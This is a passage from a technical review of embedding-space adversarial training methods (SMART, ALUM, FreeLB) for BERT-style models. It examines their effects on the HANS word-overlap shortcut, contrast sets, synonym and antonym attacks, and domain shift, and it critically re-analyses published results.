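The experiment with half the labels supports the view that smoothness doesn't reduce reliance on the word-overlap shortcut. With the squared Hellinger distance, the model scores 84.4 on MNLI, practically the same as ordinary BERT with all the labels, but only 51.8 on HANS, compared with BERT's 58.4. The penalty on unlabelled pairs made up for the missing labels on MNLI but not on HANS. This would be expected if models learn not to rely on word overlap from the few labelled pairs that contradict it, since removing half the labels removes about half of those too. These are probably single runs, so the 6.6-point difference isn't conclusive.

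*Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) makes a stronger claim for another method of this kind. It reports substantial gains over both ordinary fine-tuning and earlier adversarial methods for BERT-base trained on MNLI, with the largest gains on HANS and a medical NLI set. The paper treats both results as evidence of generalisation to new domains. They don't establish that the method removed a shortcut, because that would require results for the non-entailed half of HANS.

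FreeLB has been used alongside methods that target shortcuts in a related task, judging an argument's logic regardless of its content. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a debiased model got a ranking score of 57.53 both with FreeLB and with a KL consistency penalty, which takes less compute. The team credits FreeLB with stabilising the debiased model. When they moved to a larger model, they dropped FreeLB because of the compute it required.

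A better test would be to fine-tune BERT-base with and without SMART's penalty for the same number of epochs, using at least ten seeds each, and report accuracy on each non-entailed template. Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI takes little compute by current standards.

### Methods aimed at the shortcut

The most direct remedy is to add training examples that contradict the shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8 per cent. BERT then scored 100 per cent in all six parts of HANS, with no loss on MNLI (84.4 with the added pairs, 84.1 without). The test used the same templates, so the result mostly shows that BERT can learn those templates.

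They therefore retrained the models with some templates left out. BERT still scored 100 per cent on swaps of subject and object when it had seen none in training. On passives it scored 0 per cent whether the entailed or the non-entailed kind was missing, probably because it learned to give every passive the label of the kind it had seen. On another team's comparisons, such as whether one animal being nastier than another implies the reverse, its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28 to 73 per cent for short pairs but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

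Training on added examples can also teach a model the opposite shortcut, treating word overlap as a sign of non-entailment. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) replaced each HANS hypothesis with a copy of its premise, so the right answer was always entailment. Ordinary BERT got every pair right, but a BERT trained on augmented data got only 64 per cent. A third BERT, trained with the method from *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), got 94 per cent on these copies and 72 per cent on HANS. That method needs no new data, because it gives the model extra training on examples it learned and then forgot.

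When the added data don't come from the HANS templates, the gains are closer to those from smoothness. *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (2023) trained a small model to imitate RoBERTa-large, adding 4,695 pairs aimed at word overlap and repeating each ten times. HANS accuracy was 65.1, versus 61.8 for ordinary imitation training, and MNLI accuracy was about the same. Using only the added pairs for the imitation step raised HANS accuracy to 68.3 but lowered MNLI accuracy by 2.5 points.

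Debiasing methods usually train a second model that can exploit only the shortcut, then train the main model to rely less on what the second one learned. This works only if the second model learns the right shortcut. In *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022), a second model trained on text with shuffled word sequences helped more on HANS than one trained without the premise, because a model that never sees the premise can't learn to match its words with those in the hypothesis.

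Cheng and colleagues argue that having to know the bias in advance is a disadvantage, and that debiasing also tends to lower clean accuracy. Their smoothness training used only MNLI and raised accuracy there by about a point. This is a fair argument for smoothness training when nobody knows which shortcuts a dataset contains, but the MNLI gain also suggests that some of the improvement on HANS may come from a generally better model.

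## Contrast sets and edits that change the label

Contrast sets test for shortcuts that nobody has identified in advance, unlike HANS, which uses template sentences to test for one known shortcut. To build a contrast set, people who know a dataset well make small edits to its test examples, typically so that the correct label changes. A model that relies on a surface cue will often give the same answer to both versions. Embedding-space adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when the input changes slightly, so it could lower contrast-set scores. There is weak evidence, from one small experiment, that FreeLB does so, and there seems to be no published test of SMART or ALUM.

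### How contrast sets work

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents contrast sets for ten datasets. One of them is PERSPECTRUM, in which a model decides whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. One statement says that school uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are meant to eliminate, which opposes the claim that uniforms should be worn at school. The editors changed "worn" to "banned" in the claim, so the same statement now supports it. A model that answers "against" because the statement sounds critical of uniforms gets the original right and the edited version wrong.

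In most cases the dataset's creators wrote the edits, without a model in the loop. Contrast sets therefore don't put models at a disadvantage for resembling the ones attacked by the writers, as ANLI does. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, because an adversarial example changes the text but keeps the label.

Their main measure is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. If $C_j$ holds the $j$-th original example together with its edits, and there are $m$ such sets,

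$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\prod_{(x',y')\in C_j}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y'\big].$$

| Dataset and model | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM, RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb film reviews, BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ yes/no questions, RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Grammatical parsing, ELMo-based parser | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

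The parsing edits change what a phrase attaches to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase attaches to "talks", and in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it attaches to "demanded". The parser's prediction almost never changed. People did nearly as well on the edited examples as on the originals (93.9 versus 94.3 on IMDb), so the edited examples aren't simply harder.

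On IMDb, consistency also shows how often a model gives the same answer after an edit that flips the label. There are only two labels, so a model that does this is right on exactly one of the two versions. BERT's three scores imply that it got both versions wrong on almost no pairs, so it must have kept its answer on about 22 per cent of all pairs.

### Two opposite failures

Jia and Liang's distinction between oversensitivity and overstability applies here. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call examples that expose these two errors "fickle" and "obstinate", and show both with one MNLI pair. BERT correctly judged that a premise about employers still driving entails "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles". It switched to neutral after near-synonym swaps that included "incessant" for "continued". When "Employers" became "employee", it still predicted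 entailment with 99.5 per cent confidence.

Embedding-space adversarial training penalises only oversensitivity, because neither of its objectives rewards a model for changing its answer when the meaning changes. A model can learn to do this only from the ordinary loss, and only if the training data include sentences that differ in the relevant word.

For ordinary fine-tuned models, overstability may be the bigger problem. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LITin)* (Li, Shengshuo et al., 2020) used a computer grammar of English to rewrite MNLI pairs automatically. On edits that do not change the label, RoBERTa-large scored 91.0 per cent when both sentences became passive and 85.2 per cent when both took the form "It is Alice who is driving a car". Adding "may" to the premise changes entailment or contradiction to neutral, because the premise no longer asserts anything definite, and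 RoBERTa-large scored 15.1 per cent on these pairs. With the premise in the future tense and the hypothesis in the past, it scored 5.4 per cent.

Some of those errors come from bad labels, but not enough to explain a score of 5.4. Three experts agreed with the automatic label on only 76 per cent of a sample of label-changing pairs, against 92 per cent for the other pairs. Adding rewritten pairs to the training data raised scores on all the single label-changing edits to 99 per cent or more, much as extra pairs from the HANS templates fixed BERT's scores on HANS.

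### How training for stability could backfire

The possible conflict has four steps.

1. Pretraining gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts, and these include opposites such as "good" and "bad".
2. Adversarial training asks for the same answer, or the same label, throughout a region around "The film was good".
3. If the region is wide enough to include the embedding of "bad", the training also asks for a positive answer to "The film was bad".
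4. A contrast set contains exactly this pair, with opposite labels.

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, on film reviews with perturbed embeddings. In the model they trained without perturbations, "bad" was among the ten nearest words to "good". They explain that the two adjectives modify the same nouns, so a language model tends to treat them alike.

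The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt the conclusion. "Bad" dropped out of the list after adversarial training but stayed after training with random noise. Fine-tuning updates the embeddings too, so a model can learn to label perturbed reviews correctly by moving "good" and "bad" apart. This works best for sentiment, where the two words usually indicate opposite labels. In NLI, whether "good" or "bad" matters depends on the other sentence, so separating them helps less.

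Miyato and colleagues propose embedding-space adversarial training only as regularisation. They describe it as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

### Does the perturbation reach another word?

The third step depends on the distance between word embeddings. Suppose "good" and "bad" have embeddings of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-0.6)} \approx 0.89$ times that length. At BERT's initial scale, a word embedding has a length of about 0.55, so the two words are about 0.50 apart. Miyato and colleagues rescale their embeddings to a typical length of 16, which makes the distance about 14.3. The table shows how far each method can move "good" towards "bad", as a share of the distance between them.

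| Method and radius | All of it spent on one word | Spread evenly over the text |
|---|---|---|
| SMART and ALUM, 0.00001 per coordinate | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Miyato and colleagues, 5.0 per review (239 words) | 35% | 2% |
| FreeLB on MNLI, 0.2 per sentence (40 word pieces) | 40% | 6% |
| FreeLB's largest radius, 0.6 per sentence (40 word pieces) | 121% | 19% |

Only FreeLB's largest radius reaches "bad", and in practice FreeLB would stop short of it. It takes two or three ascent steps of at most 0.15 each and never trains on the point the last step reaches, so it can move at most 0.3 in a chosen direction. The cosine of 0.6 is an assumption, but SMART's published radius is far too small to reach "bad" at any plausible cosine.

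The perturbations in the public SMART code are much larger and mostly random. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.29 per coordinate. The midpoint between "good" and "bad" is 0.25 from "good", so the noisy "good" lands on the "bad" side about one time in five. If the published SMART models were trained this way, the conflict is possible after all, though training on the labelled data would still counteract it.

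Searching for more steps can also move a perturbed embedding closer to a neighbouring word than to its own. *SemRoDe* (2024), which introduces a defence against word substitution, reports this for FreeLB++, a later variant of FreeLB. The neighbouring word may not be a synonym, and training was less effective when these substitutions were frequent.

### FreeLB on edited reviews and sentence pairs

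The only direct test of embedding-space training seems to be a pilot experiment by Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) in *CLINE*. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on IMDb and on SNLI, with and without FreeLB, then tested each model on contrast sets and on text altered by TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms to fool a model.

| Accuracy | IMDb, synonym swaps | IMDb, contrast set | SNLI, synonym swaps | SNLI, contrast set |
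|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 88.7 | 89.8 | 48.6 | 73.0 |
| BERT-base, FreeLB | 91.9 | 87.7 | 56.1 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 93.9 | 93.0 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| RoBERTa-base, FreeLB | 95.2 | 92.6 | 58.1 | 74.6 |

FreeLB gains 1.3 to 7.5 points on the synonym swaps but loses 0.4 to 2.1 on the contrast sets. Wang and colleagues call the loss considerable and conclude that adversarial training is "useless or even harmful" for detecting changes in meaning.

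The losses are too small to support that. Gardner and colleagues' IMDb contrast set has 488 reviews, so the largest drop, 2.1 points, is about ten reviews, and the smallest is two. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points. The pilot's ordinary BERT also scores 5.6 points higher than Gardner and colleagues' BERT on what should be the same reviews, so differences in setup can evidently change scores by more than the effect in question.

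The baseline may also have had an advantage. In its main experiments, the CLINE paper fine-tuned each model with five learning rates and kept the run that did best on the contrast test set. The pilot's baseline scores are identical to those best-of-five scores, but the paper doesn't report whether the FreeLB models were selected the same way. If runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, keeping the best of five adds about 1.2 points on average, which is more than either drop in RoBERTa's score.

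Still, all four differences go the same way, which would happen by luck about one time in sixteen if they were independent. A small loss is plausible, and would be notable because FreeLB usually raises clean accuracy, which ought to help on contrast sets too. The pilot can't show whether overstability caused a loss, because the team reports neither FreeLB's consistency nor its accuracy on the original examples. They do describe a negative review of a Muppet film, full of fond remarks, that ordinary BERT classified correctly and FreeLB's BERT did not. They picked it from the cases where only FreeLB failed, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

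The source of the SNLI set is also unclear. Wang and colleagues credit it to Gardner and colleagues, whose ten datasets don't include SNLI. It probably comes from a separate collection of hand-revised SNLI pairs that Wang and colleagues also cite.

CLINE itself is a pretraining method that replaces words with synonyms and antonyms, then trains the model to represent the synonym version as similar to the original and the antonym version as different. It raises RoBERTa-base's accuracy by an average of 1.6 points across four contrast sets, and its consistency on PERSPECTRUM from 65.0 to 72.2. The team also combined CLINE with FreeLB, but reported results for the combination only on synonym swaps, where both methods should help.

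### Synonym training and antonym attacks

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence of a trade-off between the two failures, but they trained none of their models on perturbed embeddings. They tested two training methods that replace whole words. SAFER randomly swaps words for near-synonyms throughout training, and A2T adds altered examples that fool the model. They then ran two automatic attacks on each model. One replaces any number of words with synonyms and succeeds if the model's answer changes. The other replaces one word with its antonym and succeeds if the answer stays the same. The table gives the attack success rates on MNLI, where lower is better.

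| MNLI | Clean accuracy | Antonym attack success | Synonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4 | 56.5 | 21.7 |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8 | 63.3 | 10.6 |
| BERT, balanced training | 84.7 | 34.3 | 25.7 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7 | 55.9 | 30.9 |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0 | 56.8 | 19.8 |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2 | 67.2 | 10.0 |
| RoBERTa, balanced training | 87.4 | 33.0 | 27.5 |

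SAFER makes synonym attacks much less successful, but it raises the success rate of antonym attacks by 5.9 points for BERT and 11.3 for RoBERTa. These figures are averages over three runs with standard deviations of about 2 points or less, so the trade-off looks real. Smaller training batches made the trade-off worse.

Chen and colleagues write that SAFER and A2T both leave models more vulnerable to antonym attacks, but their A2T results don't support this. On MNLI, A2T lowers the attack success rate by one point for BERT and raises it by one point for RoBERTa. On duplicate question detection, it lowers BERT's rate from 44.9% to 36.3%. Chen and colleagues also tested adding or removing "not", and found a trade-off for SAFER on duplicate questions but no significant one on MNLI.

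The antonym success rates also overstate the problem, because the attacker assumes that an antonym changes the label and nobody checked each case. In one of the paper's examples, changing "the weather is great" to "the weather is bad" doesn't affect the entailment, which depends on the rest of the sentence. A model that correctly keeps its answer there would count as fooled.

SAFER's perturbations are word substitutions, so the region where it trains the model to give the same prediction certainly includes other words. It takes its synonyms from nearest neighbours in a standard set of word vectors, which can place opposites close together. FreeLB's perturbations on MNLI are smaller and fall between words, so any loss on label-changing edits should also be smaller. The results of CLINE's pilot are consistent with this but too imprecise to confirm it.

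To reduce both failures, Chen and colleagues add a loss that compares three versions of each sentence, the original $x$, a synonym version $x_s$ and an antonym version $x_a$:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_s) + m - d(x, x_a)\big).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the model's representations and $m$ is a margin. The loss is zero only when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least $m$. After this training, antonym attacks succeed far less often than against the ordinary model, and synonym attacks succeed somewhat less often. The antonyms in training and in the attack come from the same kind of substitution list, so part of the gain comes from the model's familiarity with such substitutions. But the method, like CLINE, provides information about which small changes matter, and a ball around an embedding can't provide this.

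### Recent contrast sets, and SMART and ALUM

Language models can now write contrast sets. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (Lin, 2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to make 3,000 label-changing edits to SNLI hypotheses in 90 minutes. ELECTRA-small scored 89.0 per cent on the ordinary test set, 83.2 on these edits and 85.0 on a second generated set. These drops are mild, perhaps because the prompts asked for obvious changes of label.

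Lin then added the first 3,000 edits to the 550,000 training examples, which the paper calls "adversarial training". Accuracy rose to 90.6 on those edits, which the model had now seen, and to 87.9 on the second set, a 2.9-point gain that is well outside sampling error. However, Lin made the training edits from SNLI's test examples, so the model may have seen some of the second set's premises in training.

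For SMART and ALUM, this report can offer only predictions, not contrast-set results. At its published perturbation radius, SMART should have no direct effect on contrast-set performance, and any gain would come from better fine-tuning. At the much larger perturbations in the public code, it could make models more overstable. ALUM differs because it perturbs embeddings while the model predicts hidden words. Changing "good" to "bad" in "The film was good, so we stayed to the end" ought to change what the model expects later in the sentence, and a smoothness penalty wide enough to cover both words would discourage that. Comparing each method's consistency score on Gardner and colleagues' public contrast sets with that of the same model fine-tuned normally would test both predictions.

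## Shifts of domain and genre

Unlike a contrast set, which edits individual test examples, a domain shift changes the source or genre of the text but not the task, as when a model trained on the sentiment of film reviews has to judge restaurant reviews. Li and colleagues define such a shift as a difference between the distributions of training and test inputs, $P_0(X) \neq P(X)$. The new text isn't written to fool a model, but Li and colleagues suggest that an adversarial attack also counts as a shift, to a distribution that surrounds the original one. If so, training against small perturbations might also help with new sources, and Jiang and colleagues claim that SMART does.

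### MNLI's unseen genres

MNLI's training pairs come from five genres, including fiction and telephone conversations. Its matched development set covers the same five genres, and its mismatched set covers five others, including letters and face-to-face conversations. Each development set has about 9,800 pairs. The next table shows gains over the ordinary model in brackets.

| Development accuracy | Seen genres | Unseen genres |
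|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| BERT-base, pretrained for longer | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| BERT-base with SMART | 85.6 (+1.1) | 86.0 (+1.6) |
| BERT-base with ALUM | 85.8 (+1.3) | 86.1 (+1.7) |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| RoBERTa-large with SMART | 91.1 (+0.9) | 91.3 (+1.1) |

Ordinary BERT scores only 0.1 points lower on the unseen genres than on the seen ones, and ordinary RoBERTa scores no lower, so there is almost no domain-shift problem for SMART to fix. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMART "alleviates the domain shifting issue", because it scores higher on the unseen genres than on the seen ones.

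A model can also score higher on unseen genres because their sentence pairs happen to be easier. On GLUE's MNLI test sets, people score 92.0 on the seen genres and 92.8 on the unseen ones. SMART's RoBERTa scores 91.0 and 90.8 on the same sets, so it does worse on the unseen genres, the opposite of the pattern that Jiang and colleagues rely on.

A better argument for SMART is that its gain is 0.5 points larger on unseen genres than on seen ones. The difference for ALUM is 0.4 points, or 0.5 against the BERT that Liu and colleagues pretrained for longer. On GLUE's test sets, a FreeLB ensemble gains 0.3 points over a RoBERTa ensemble on seen genres and 0.5 on unseen ones. The gain is larger on unseen genres in every comparison, but half a point is only about 50 pairs. If exactly one of two models is right on 8 per cent of the pairs, the standard error is 0.3 points for each gain and 0.4 for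 the difference between two gains. The SMART and ALUM results are also not independent, because the two papers use the same development sets and report the same baseline scores.

### SNLI and SciTail with few labels

Jiang and colleagues also test what they call domain adaptation. They start from MT-DNN, a BERT model already trained jointly on most of the GLUE tasks, and fine-tune it on small samples of SNLI or SciTail, an NLI dataset built from science questions.

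| Training examples | BERT-base | MT-DNN | MT-DNN with SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, 549 | 52.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| SNLI, 5,493 | 78.1 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| SNLI, 549,367 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| SciTail, 23 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 82.3 |
| SciTail, 235 | 82.2 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| SciTail, 23,596 | 94.3 | 95.8 | 96.1 |

With 549 SNLI training pairs, MT-DNN with SMART beats BERT by 30.2 points, and MT-DNN alone beats it by 29.6. With 23 SciTail pairs, the margins are 31.1 and 30.7. MT-DNN's large lead isn't surprising, because it had already been trained on MNLI, which has about 393,000 labelled NLI pairs.

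SMART adds 0.1 to 0.8 points on SNLI and 0.2 to 0.4 on SciTail across the four sample sizes. The gain at every size is mild evidence of a real effect, but 0.4 points on SciTail's development set is about five pairs. Jiang and colleagues don't report small-sample results for SMART without the multi-task stage, which are needed to test their overfitting argument. With all the labels, SMART alone raises BERT-base's test accuracy by 0.3 points on SNLI and 1.2 on SciTail, while MT-DNN alone raises it by 0.3 and 2.1.

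In these experiments, and in ALUM's on biomedical text, each model's final training data come from the dataset it is tested on, so the domain doesn't shift between training and testing. Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT-base on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned and tested it on finding the names of genes, diseases and similar entities in research abstracts. ALUM raised F1 by 1.4, 2.3 and 0.8 points on three datasets, compared with a BERT pretrained for a million steps. The comparison leaves out the longer-trained control, and on MNLI longer training accounts for 0.5 of ALUM's 1.3-point gain. The results suggest that adversarial pretraining gives a better starting point even for unfamiliar text, though the benefit is a little smaller than these gains.

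### A guarantee for nearby distributions

*Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason why training on perturbations should help with out-of-distribution (OOD) data. It measures the size of a shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another. In the version called $W_\infty$, the distance is the farthest that any example has to move under the best possible matching. The theory bounds the model's average loss on the worst distribution within distance $r$ of the training distribution $P_0$.

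The bound depends on how steady the loss is around each training example. Write $L(x)$ for the loss on the embedded sentence $x$. Yi and colleagues call a model input-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 2r} |L(x+\delta) - L(x)|\Big] \le \epsilon,$$

where the average is over the training examples. If this holds, then with probability at least $1-\theta$, the worst average loss in the ball differs from the training loss by at most

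$$\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2 + 2\log(1/\theta)}{n}}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, $d$ is the number of input coordinates, $D$ is the largest distance between two inputs, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in their coordinates, and $n$ is the number of training examples.

The bound relies on having enough training data that nearly every new example from the original distribution lies within $r$ of some training example. A shift inside the ball moves it at most $r$ farther away. If the loss changes little within $2r$ of each training example, it can't be much higher on the shifted example than on the nearby training example.

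The worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus the largest rise within the radius, so adversarial training, which minimises the worst-case loss, also reduces the rise. Yi and colleagues prove that this training finds an input-robust model, but they need several assumptions, including that the loss within the radius is strongly concave in the perturbation. That assumption could hold for the worst-case loss, but it fails for the smoothness penalty in SMART and ALUM, because the penalty has a minimum at zero perturbation. The convergence proof therefore doesn't cover these two methods. The first bound still does, because it applies to any input-robust model, however it was trained.

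Yi and colleagues state that the bounds become vacuous when $r$ is large, and give as an example a model trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. To cover a distant shift, the loss must stay steady over a region that may include examples with other labels. At the extreme, the region covers all the data, so the model's output must be almost constant.

For text, the bound is also vacuous when $r$ is small. A sentence of 40 word pieces in BERT-base has $40 \times 768 = 30{,}720$ coordinates, and at BERT's initial scale $D$ is at least about 700. With MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, the square root falls below 1 only if $r$ is more than about 80. Two sentences' embeddings rarely differ by more than 0.2 in any coordinate at that scale, so a ball of radius 80 contains every possible sentence. For any smaller $r$, the bound is larger than $M$ and guarantees nothing. The theory may still identify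 the right mechanism, but it doesn't predict that a BERT trained this way will do better on letters or restaurant reviews.

Another theorem by Yi and colleagues, which could be used to support ALUM, bounds a pretrained model's loss on a new task by its worst loss near the pretraining data plus $2M \times \mathrm{TV}$. Here $M$ is the maximum possible loss and TV is the total variation distance between the two data distributions, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The bound is therefore useless once TV exceeds one half, and Wikipedia and film reviews are surely farther apart than that. Yi and colleagues tested adversarial pretraining only on images.

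The theory fits their image results better. When they added strong random noise to small photographs, ordinary training scored 35 per cent and adversarial training scored 70 or 80, depending on how they limited the perturbation. Noise is a small change to every pixel, which is the kind of change the ball describes. When they lowered the contrast instead, ordinary training scored 37 per cent and adversarial training scored 19 or 16. They attribute this loss to the way such changes rescale the perturbation. A change of genre isn't a small change to every word, so it isn't clear that it is more like noise than low contrast.

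### Tests on new sources of text

For language, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for ten epochs with perturbed embeddings, using the worst-case loss. They limited either the length of the perturbation ($\ell_2$) or its largest coordinate ($\ell_\infty$). They took the test pairs from *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), which had found noticeable performance drops on sentence similarity (STS-B) and between the film review datasets SST-2 and IMDb, but only minor drops across MNLI genres. SST-2 contains short extracts from professional reviews, while IMDb contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. STS-B measures how well a model's similarity ratings correlate with people's.

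Each cell below gives the score on the training source, then the score on the new source, with the gap in brackets.

| Trained on → tested on | Ordinary | $\ell_2$ limit | $\ell_\infty$ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 93.57, 90.06 (−3.51) | 93.57, 91.50 (−2.07) | 93.92, 91.32 (−2.60) |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 94.36, 87.00 (−7.36) | 94.88, 88.53 (−6.35) | 94.68, 88.07 (−6.61) |
| MNLI telephone → letters | 83.01, 82.45 (−0.56) | 83.16, 83.76 (+0.60) | 82.90, 84.07 (+1.17) |
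| MNLI telephone → face-to-face | 83.01, 81.56 (−1.45) | 83.16, 83.59 (+0.43) | 82.90, 83.59 (+0.69) |
| STS-B image captions → video captions | 98.38, 89.52 (−8.86) | 97.81, 90.61 (−7.20) | 96.39, 90.09 (−6.30) |
| STS-B video captions → image captions | 98.55, 84.12 (−14.43) | 97.45, 83.63 (−13.82) | 96.65, 83.11 (−13.54) |
| STS-B headlines → news paraphrases | 97.59, 62.07 (−35.52) | 96.73, 64.48 (−32.25) | 95.75, 67.67 (−28.08) |
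| STS-B news paraphrases → headlines | 97.55, 75.58 (−21.97) | 97.33, 75.27 (−22.06) | 97.55, 76.12 (−21.43) |

Yi and colleagues report the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores to remove the general benefit of adversarial training, which FreeLB had already shown to raise clean accuracy. This is reasonable, but the gap can also shrink because the in-distribution score falls. In the shift from video captions to image captions, both forms of adversarial training narrow the gap but score worse than ordinary training on both sources, so someone judging by the gap alone would count this as an improvement in robustness.

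The first scores on STS-B, 96 to 98, are also suspiciously high, since Jiang and colleagues' BERT-base scored 89 on the whole STS-B development set. The test on the training source may have included sentence pairs the model had trained on. If so, the gap would partly measure memorisation, which any regulariser would reduce.

The sentiment and MNLI results are more convincing because clean accuracy hardly changes. A model trained on SST-2 with the $\ell_2$ limit gains nothing on SST-2 and 1.4 points on IMDb. IMDb's test set has 25,000 reviews, so if Yi and colleagues used all of it, the gain is too large to be sampling error. A model trained on IMDb gains 1.5 points on SST-2, which is about 13 extracts.

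On MNLI, the adversarially trained models gain 1.3 to 2.0 points on the unseen genres and almost nothing on telephone conversations. This difference is larger than SMART's half a point, perhaps because these models were trained on a single genre. Each MNLI genre has about 2,000 development pairs, so the gain of 2.0 points on face-to-face conversations is about 40 pairs. Yi and colleagues report one figure per cell and no spread between runs. Still, the $\ell_\infty$ version beats ordinary training on seven of the eight new sources and the $\ell_2$ version does so on six, which is fairly good evidence of a modest benefit on mild shifts.

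### From film reviews to Yelp, and word substitutions

Altinisik and colleagues tested the same models on a new source and under attack, so their results can show whether the two kinds of robustness go together. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, either IMDb or a set of short extracts called MR, and tested it on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. They then ran four automatic attacks that replace words to change the model's prediction. The table gives the average attack success rate, where lower is better. It includes two methods that alter the text itself. A2T trains on word substitutions, and back-translation adds copies of the training reviews translated into another language and back.

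| Training method | IMDb | Yelp | Attack success | MR | Yelp | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 91.2 | 63.8 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 62.0 |
| Embeddings, worst-case loss | 93.8 | 92.1 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 60.5 |
| Embeddings, smoothness | 93.2 | 92.1 | 71.4 | 86.5 | 81.8 | 61.5 |
| Back-translation | 93.4 | 91.5 | 41.6 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 56.5 |
| A2T | 92.6 | 90.0 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 56.1 |

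The first three columns of results are for models trained on IMDb and the last three for models trained on MR.

Training on IMDb with either embedding-space method gains 0.9 points on Yelp but leaves the model easier to attack than ordinary BERT. Training on MR with the worst-case loss gains 1.1 points on Yelp, slightly less than the 1.3 points it gains on MR itself, and lowers the attack success rate by 1.5 points.

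The smoothness objective, by contrast, gains 1.2 points on MR but loses 5.3 on Yelp. Altinisik and colleagues don't explain this result. If they used Yelp's full test set of 38,000 reviews, the sampling error is about a quarter of a point, which is too small to account for the loss. Variation between training runs could account for it. The 100 BERT models trained for HANS had almost identical clean accuracy but very different scores on unfamiliar examples, and Altinisik and colleagues report only one figure per method. Either way, SMART and ALUM use this objective, and its clean gain here did not carry over to Yelp.

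They suggest that it resists attacks poorly because sentiment labels are noisy, as opinions aren't strictly positive or negative. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, prefer the smoothness objective when labels are noisy.

The effect also differs greatly between attacks, which the averages don't show. For models trained on IMDb, the worst-case loss cuts the success rate of the A2T attack from 59.5 to 43.0 per cent but raises that of TextFooler from 80.6 to 94.7. A2T chooses which word to replace by the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding, and embedding-space training reduces this gradient. TextFooler deletes words one at a time and measures the change in the prediction, so it doesn't need the gradient. The training may have hidden the information that A2T uses without making the model any harder to fool. Altinisik and colleagues also limited their perturbations to a length of 0.003,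 hundreds of times smaller than the estimated distance between two words, so there was little reason to expect protection against real word substitutions.

Back-translation has the lowest attack success rate on IMDb and matches or slightly beats ordinary BERT on Yelp, so a method can resist attacks and still cope with a new source. Training on IMDb took 210 minutes with back-translation, compared with about 160 for the embedding-space methods and 1,600 for A2T.

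### GLUE-X and BOSS

A few dataset pairs can't show how well a method works under domain shift in general. Two benchmarks cover more, but only one seems to include a test of embedding-space adversarial training.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, fine-tuned pretrained models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them, without further training, on 15 datasets from other sources. A model trained on SST-2, for example, was tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. Scores fell by an average of 20 per cent. The study also compared ordinary fine-tuning with training only the new top layer, and with training the top layer first and then the whole model. With RoBERTa-base and MNLI, the two-stage method scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted tests. The study didn't test adversarial training.

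For MNLI, the shifted tests in GLUE-X are the unseen genres, SNLI, and SICK, a set of simple sentence pairs. BERT-base averages 70.9 over the three. It scores about 84 on the unseen genres, so if the three count equally, it must average about 64 on SNLI and SICK. Moving to another dataset is therefore much harder than moving to another MNLI genre. Jiang et al. and Liu et al. trained on SNLI whenever they tested on it, so neither paper shows whether SMART or ALUM helps with this harder shift.

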